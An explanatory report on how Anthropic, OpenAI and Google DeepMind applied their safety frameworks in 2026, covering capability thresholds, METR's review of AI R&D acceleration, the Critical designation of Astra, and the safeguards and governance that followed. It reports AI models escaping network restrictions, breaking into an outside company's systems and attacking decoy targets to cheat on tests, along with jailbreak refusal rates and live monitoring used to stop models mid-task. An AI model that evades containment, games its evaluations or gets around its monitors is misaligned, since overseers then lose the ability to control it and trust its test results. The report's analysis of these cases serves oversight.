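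The success rate was low in both groups. Most novices did not complete the practical work even with help from models that do well on written biology tests, which is evidence that scores on proxy tasks overstate the danger from this kind of user. But the participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from those models and much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. In the same reply about Anthropic's safeguards, Amodei wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". He gave no figures there, so those trials are hard to compare with this one.

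Anthropic's June 2026 finding on Claude Mythos 5 concerned much more skilled users. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced actors but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both judgements can be true because the current definition of the threshold requires the model to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists. A model might save a team of biologists months of reading and failed experiments without replacing that specialist.

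The finding therefore depends heavily on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic had revised on 26 May, only weeks before. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version, but does not explain in its changelog entry whether the revision made the threshold harder to cross, or whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it as previously written. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi observes that Anthropic's definitions have changed from simpler statements to more specific ones. Specific definitions are easier for outsiders to check, but each added condition gives a model another way to stay below the threshold.

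### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically, because a tester can build a network and let the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

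Three successes are significant for a threshold based on ability, even though the model usually failed. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵). But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders who would block the next four. The result shows that the model could chain many steps together against a weakly defended target, but it doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

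Such a result could count towards a threshold under OpenAI's framework, but not under Anthropic's, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. thezvi called it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of the core threats in its August Risk Report. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thought that in practice Anthropic needed to deal with them.

### Automated AI research: from February to August 2026

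Anthropic can look for evidence of automated research in its own laboratory. If AI is speeding up AI development, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than before. This avoids the gap between a proxy task and real research, but many other things can speed up a company's progress, and the company holds nearly all the data.

In February 2026 Anthropic was still using an older threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that finding depended partly on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those alone, Anthropic did some of the work that a crossing would have required by publishing a report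 on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It had promised such reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic made a related claim in its February Risk Report, arguing that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had shared additional non-public material with the reviewers. METR objected to the support for the claim, which could still be true. METR (2026) published this review in May with an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report too.

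By then Anthropic had its new threshold, based on a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The first wording had left some readers unsure whether this meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it did not. This greatly changed the evidence needed, because a company can ask its staff how productive they feel, but it needs a history of model performance to measure progress.

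In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic publicly reported that leading indicators showed a less than twofold acceleration. According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the confidential version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was literally accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to 2, which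 was the most important fact at this threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

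In May 2025 that degree of doubt was enough for Anthropic to activate stronger protections against biological weapons. The newer threshold has a different burden of proof. Anthropic considers it met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, so a plausible crossing does not count until Anthropic makes that determination. The change is defensible because nobody could confidently rule out small accelerations, but it means that uncertainty no longer triggers caution automatically.

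### METR's external assessment

METR carried out a much larger study alongside this review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

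Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

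METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean that it was now gaining 19. METR's figures differ considerably with the method:

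| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

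Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. A model can get much better at programming puzzles with a definite answer without getting equally better at choosing which experiment to run. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. The threshold, however, requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

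Outsiders could not easily have found the acceleration from public information. thezvi notes that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in speed. That would not meet the threshold, which requires a sustained faster rate. METR included several unreleased models, which make a single jump much harder to believe. They also explain most of the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 that Anthropic had given shortly before in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

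Employees' own estimates suggested a far larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the estimate for Mythos 5 had been half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

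### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A doubling counts towards the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR estimated AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed that this figure was uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

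These estimates fall well short of a doubling when measured against one of Anthropic's two baselines, the rate of progress it would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, other factors account for the remaining 0.18, so progress without AI would now run at 1.18. The actual rate is about 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18). With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double what it would be without AI.

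This is a simple way to divide the increase, and both inputs are uncertain. An acceleration of 3, which would not have surprised METR, would pass the test. The observed data therefore do not establish a crossing, but Anthropic is again unable to rule one out.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further, concluding that the threshold appears to have been crossed already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential version. She summarises the rule as comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Against that baseline, 1.9 is close enough to 2 that the uncertainty could easily cover the difference. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which comparison a reader emphasises.

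The definition also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

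### What Anthropic determined in November

Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR finished its work, so some of the company's most important statements about the threshold appeared in documents for investors. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met.

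The day before, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. That assessment covered one existing model, whereas in the prospectus Anthropic assessed, as the definition allows, its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

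The other way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic did not claim that its models could do this, and in the system card it judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

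Outsiders can check little of the forecast behind the determination. Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not discuss them because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

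Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

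His argument about the roadmap is plausible for the methods that produced the acceleration. It is weaker for the size of the effect, since a competitor who knows the figure was 1.97 rather than "less than 2" learns little about how to train a model. thezvi thought the redactions were acceptable if the alternative was no report at all, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

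## Safeguards and release decisions: what a crossing requires

When a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule that out, it has to choose safeguards, judge whether they are adequate, and decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI ties these steps to the level the model has reached, while Anthropic covers most of them in a periodic report on all its models.

### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

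OpenAI may not deploy a model at its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the safeguards must do this during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The timing matters for cyberattacks because a filter on customers' requests can stop a criminal from misusing a released model, but it can't stop a model from breaking out of a test environment before release.

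In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set these main requirements:

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
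| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

Cybersecurity has an extra requirement at High because a model that can automate attacks could also attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group immediately accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing it. OpenAI denied the accusation.

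The instruction for Critical is short because OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be safe enough. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the missing response to Critical capabilities as an important open question.

### From test results to a release

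Version 2 sets out a procedure for each new model or major change that could plausibly reach a threshold and that existing safeguards don't already cover:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests.
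3. If the model has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
4. The advisory group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
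6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI can start work on safeguards before a formal finding if a model seems likely to cross.

The Safeguards Report must address malicious users and a misaligned model separately. Against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under a jailbreak, that monitoring would catch people before they did much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. One argument may be enough for a given route to harm. For example, a company that gives a model only to vetted hospital security teams can rely less on refusals than one that sells it to everybody.

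OpenAI used to retest a model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on and treat a lower score as evidence of safety. It dropped this approach in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, calling it flawed, and now assesses each safeguard. The change makes sense, since a model that refuses every question in a standard test gets a low score even if a determined attacker could quickly get it to answer. But OpenAI sets no figure for how much risk may remain, so the people in the procedure decide what "sufficiently" means.

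OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The leadership can also act without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the group advised against a release and the chief executive approved it, the release would go ahead unless the board stepped in. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course, but version 2 doesn't require the board or its committee to vote before each release. This allows quick decisions in an emergency, but it also means that the board, the main check on the chief executive, may not review a decision until after it has been made.

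The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop being valid. OpenAI says in the framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This practice became important with Astra.

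### Anthropic's three columns

Anthropic sets out its response to each threshold in a table with three columns. The first gives the threshold, the second gives Anthropic's own plan, and the third gives what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's version 3.4, in shortened form, contains the following:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
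|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, such as filters, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and security for the weights | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make a similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers |
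| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research | Carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results with external review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

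Anthropic commits only to the second column. It says it can't promise to follow the third unilaterally because the overall risk also depends on what other developers do.

The gap between Anthropic's industry recommendation and its own plan is widest for automated research. The recommendation probably calls for security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation, so that even top-tier states would be unlikely to steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. It also calls for controls that would stop any employee, including the chief executive, from bypassing the company's internal rules on use. Anthropic plans to complete significant research projects on unprecedented security. It could complete them all and still fall short of its recommendation because it could not keep out the best-equipped attackers.

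For non-novel weapons and for misalignment, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations but does not guarantee that it will. It publishes more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself against them, but it describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

After a crossing, Anthropic is expected to apply the protections in the plan and publish an explanation of the risk. Development doesn't automatically stop, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

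### Risk Reports

Anthropic gives that explanation in its Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models, along with internal models that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. These include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

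For each threat, Anthropic has to describe the evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It also has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the industry recommendation. It then explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in its previous report, along with any roadmap goals it missed.

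A Risk Report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date might not be covered by a Risk Report for about seven months, if the next one came at the end of the six-month limit. To partly close this gap, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of that finding.

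Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees Anthropic created to help hold it to its public mission.

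The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add given what other developers' models already do. Suppose Anthropic concluded that AI systems across the industry posed a high risk of biological attack, but that withdrawing its own model would hardly change the danger because attackers could use a competitor's. That argument could be correct, but every competing company could make it at the same time, so there is good reason not to leave the judgment to two executives. In such cases, Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

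Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports one decision to go ahead. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must obtain external review of a Risk Report when the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold and has a public version so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any other time, and Anthropic can choose to have one.

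Under the first rule, a model with dangerous biological abilities would not trigger a review, however much Anthropic redacted. A model that had crossed the research threshold would not trigger one either if Anthropic published nearly everything important about it. The responsible scaling officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full version and can object if they think Anthropic redacted too much from the public one.

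The reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic, and reasons to be candid. The trust approves the choice of reviewers. At least one reviewer sees each part of the report, with redactions only where the law requires them or where Anthropic needs them to protect its legal rights. The reviewers then publish their views on the reasoning and on whether the redactions are justified, without revealing confidential details.

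The weakness of these reviews is that the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for them. Reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. A critical review could still embarrass the company or persuade it to change course. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this.

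The two-part rule did not require METR's review of the August 2026 report, because Anthropic had not yet found that it had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic announced that finding in November. If it reaches the same finding about the models in its next report and redacts that report as heavily as the last one, it will have to obtain an external review.

### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it tests models for early signs that they are approaching a critical capability level. If a model reaches a level that calls for safeguards against misuse, staff develop them and write a safety case arguing that they reduce the risk enough. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. For advanced levels of automated AI research, it extended this kind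 of review to large-scale internal use. It also recommends stronger protection of model weights for some capability levels than for others. The review process is closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's because it comes before a particular model's release.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a partial pause

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and it announced this the next day. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

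OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the first response. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

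On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met the new standard. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Safety and alignment work was to move to the more secure systems first.

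The framework was not the only reason for all of this. OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems, and used the time to secure its research environment. Both the incident and Astra's test results gave OpenAI reason to slow down, and its account doesn't show how much it would have paused for the test results alone. The framework's effect is easier to see in the stricter rules for Astra, which OpenAI linked directly to the finding of 7 August.

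OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that nothing was wrong.

On 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. It did not publicly classify the existing version as Critical, the most dangerous level in its framework, until four days later.

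### The Critical designation

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded from three kinds of test that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed there.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

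The unreported flaws are the strongest part of this evidence, because a model can't have memorised an unpublished answer and because the threshold concerns previously unknown flaws. The evidence is weaker on breadth. A Critical model must be able to do this in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI may have had other examples, but an outsider can't confirm from these that Astra met the full definition. OpenAI's judgement was at least cautious, since treating a slightly weaker model as Critical would lead to more protection than the model needed.

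### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both malicious users and a model acting without permission. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often, added automated checks outside the model, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

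The share that got past the model's refusals thus fell from 41% to 8.5%, but a persistent attacker could still get past them. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and the outer checks may stop a request that the model accepts. Still, the figure shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone for a model with these abilities.

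To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and placed decoy targets nearby, which a model could attack to try to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around a separate system that had refused it permission to act. These are large improvements, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and Astra may have recognised them as tests. OpenAI added live monitoring that can stop Astra mid-task, and said its goal was a model aligned well enough never to trigger that monitoring.

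On this basis, the company judged that the remaining risk was low enough for release. The post doesn't identify who approved the decision. Under version 2, the advisory group would have made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee would have decided.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The restriction applied to particular abilities. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers received access for advanced work first, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

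OpenAI warned that its checks might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. For example, a false alarm could end a task that a company had left Astra to run overnight, such as reorganising its accounts. Defenders looking for flaws in their own software have the most reason to want the restricted abilities, but most of them had to wait for access.

OpenAI continued its assessment after the release. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) that described "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, as built on existing abilities. The same model may be more dangerous when it runs all day than when it answers one question at a time, so version 2 can require a fresh assessment if a significant new feature makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. The advisory group settles unclear cases.

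### What OpenAI had planned and what it devised

The framework gave OpenAI a definition of Critical and a reason to act before release, but much less guidance on what to do next.

| Question | Version 2 in April 2025 | OpenAI's response in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as Critical? | A definition with two alternative conditions | The same definition |
| Must development stop? | Yes, until OpenAI has specified standards for this level | It paused work that did not meet new controls and continued the rest |
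| Which safeguards are enough? | Unspecified | Stronger isolation and weight security, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment, better resistance to misuse |
| Who may use the dangerous abilities? | Unspecified for Critical, though limiting access to trusted users is one option at High | Testers first, then approved defenders |

Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. On a strict reading, all further development of Astra, including small training runs, should have stopped on 7 August. This is because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, its practice was to treat such models as having crossed it, and it had not published a Critical standard.

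OpenAI's conduct also fits a looser reading, in which the new security controls were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue and the rest had to wait. The text allows this because OpenAI never promised to publish the standard first or to have outsiders approve it. But a company that can write the standard in the week it needs it can also decide how long the halt lasts. The rule still had some effect, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and accepted large costs, but how much protection it gave depended mostly on judgements OpenAI made under pressure in August.

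### The rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but did not. On 18 August it announced that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. In its post, OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and unified its safeguards across training and deployment.

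The first detailed proposals concerned training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines included tamper-proof records of agents' actions and alerts that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify these practices, but called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

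By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before external deployment to customers. The company said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, with oversight by the board committee. OpenAI had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

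A review before release comes too late for some dangers, as an incident on 20 September shows. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, says that a research model in training used a configuration error to get past its network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

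## Voluntary commitment: how far a framework binds the company that wrote it

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own frameworks, can change them, and judge their own compliance. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developer still chooses most of what it promises. How far a framework binds a company therefore depends on how each clause is worded and what consequences the company faces for rewriting the framework.

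### Four strengths of statement

One way to judge how strongly a clause binds a company is to ask what would count as breaking it. A conditional promise commits the company to act if a stated event occurs, so the company breaks it by failing to act when the event happens. A public goal is a target announced in advance, and a company that misses it has failed but hasn't broken a promise. A recommendation to others sets out what every developer should do, and a company can make one without meeting it. A description of practice covers what the company does now. It can be false, but the company may change the practice at any time unless it has separately promised to keep it.

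Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) both contain examples of each:

| Strength | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | If a model in training matches one that needs ASL-3 security, pause training until that security is in place | If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk |
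| Public goal | Reach ASL-3 security, or come close, by the time a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Targets in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as central records of all critical AI development |
| Recommendation to others | The whole industry should adopt the same required safeguards | Every frontier developer should make a strong argument for safety at each threshold |
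| Description of practice | Anthropic keeps a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that concern it | The account of current safeguards in each Risk Report |

A single passage can contain commitments of different strengths. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic could remove a safeguard it had described in a Risk Report and still keep its promise by disclosing the removal. But Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

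In both versions, Anthropic also makes unconditional promises to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. These promises are much easier to keep than a promise to stop training. The annual review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a company could pass it after making a reckless decision.

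Versions 2.2 and 3.4 differ most in their conditional promises. The most important ones in version 2.2 determined whether Anthropic could train or release a model, while most of those in version 3.4 determine what Anthropic must publish and who must see it.

### The promise in version 2.2

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If the stricter ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, it could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was adequate, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one. If the problem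 was security, it would delete the weights. Anthropic expected it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

Under a separate rule for training, if a model lacked the ASL-3 security it needed, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability, and would pause any training run that reached the first model's level of ability. This rule depended only on security, so Anthropic could continue training with inadequate filters on customers' requests if the weights were well enough protected against theft.

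In a footnote to the promise, Anthropic also said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

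This exit was much narrower in 2023. The original policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund that gives their own views and was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened the exception in the policy's second version.

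### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Its main reason was a collective action problem, in which no company can secure a good outcome by acting alone. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

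Suppose that five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the combined chance falls to about 3.9%. But its customers may move to the other four. If this raises each rival's contribution to 1.33%, the combined chance rises to about 5.2%, slightly higher than before the pause. Whether a pause increases the risk therefore depends on how much activity moves to rivals and how much less safely they handle it. An increase is less likely if the pause also persuades rivals or governments to act.

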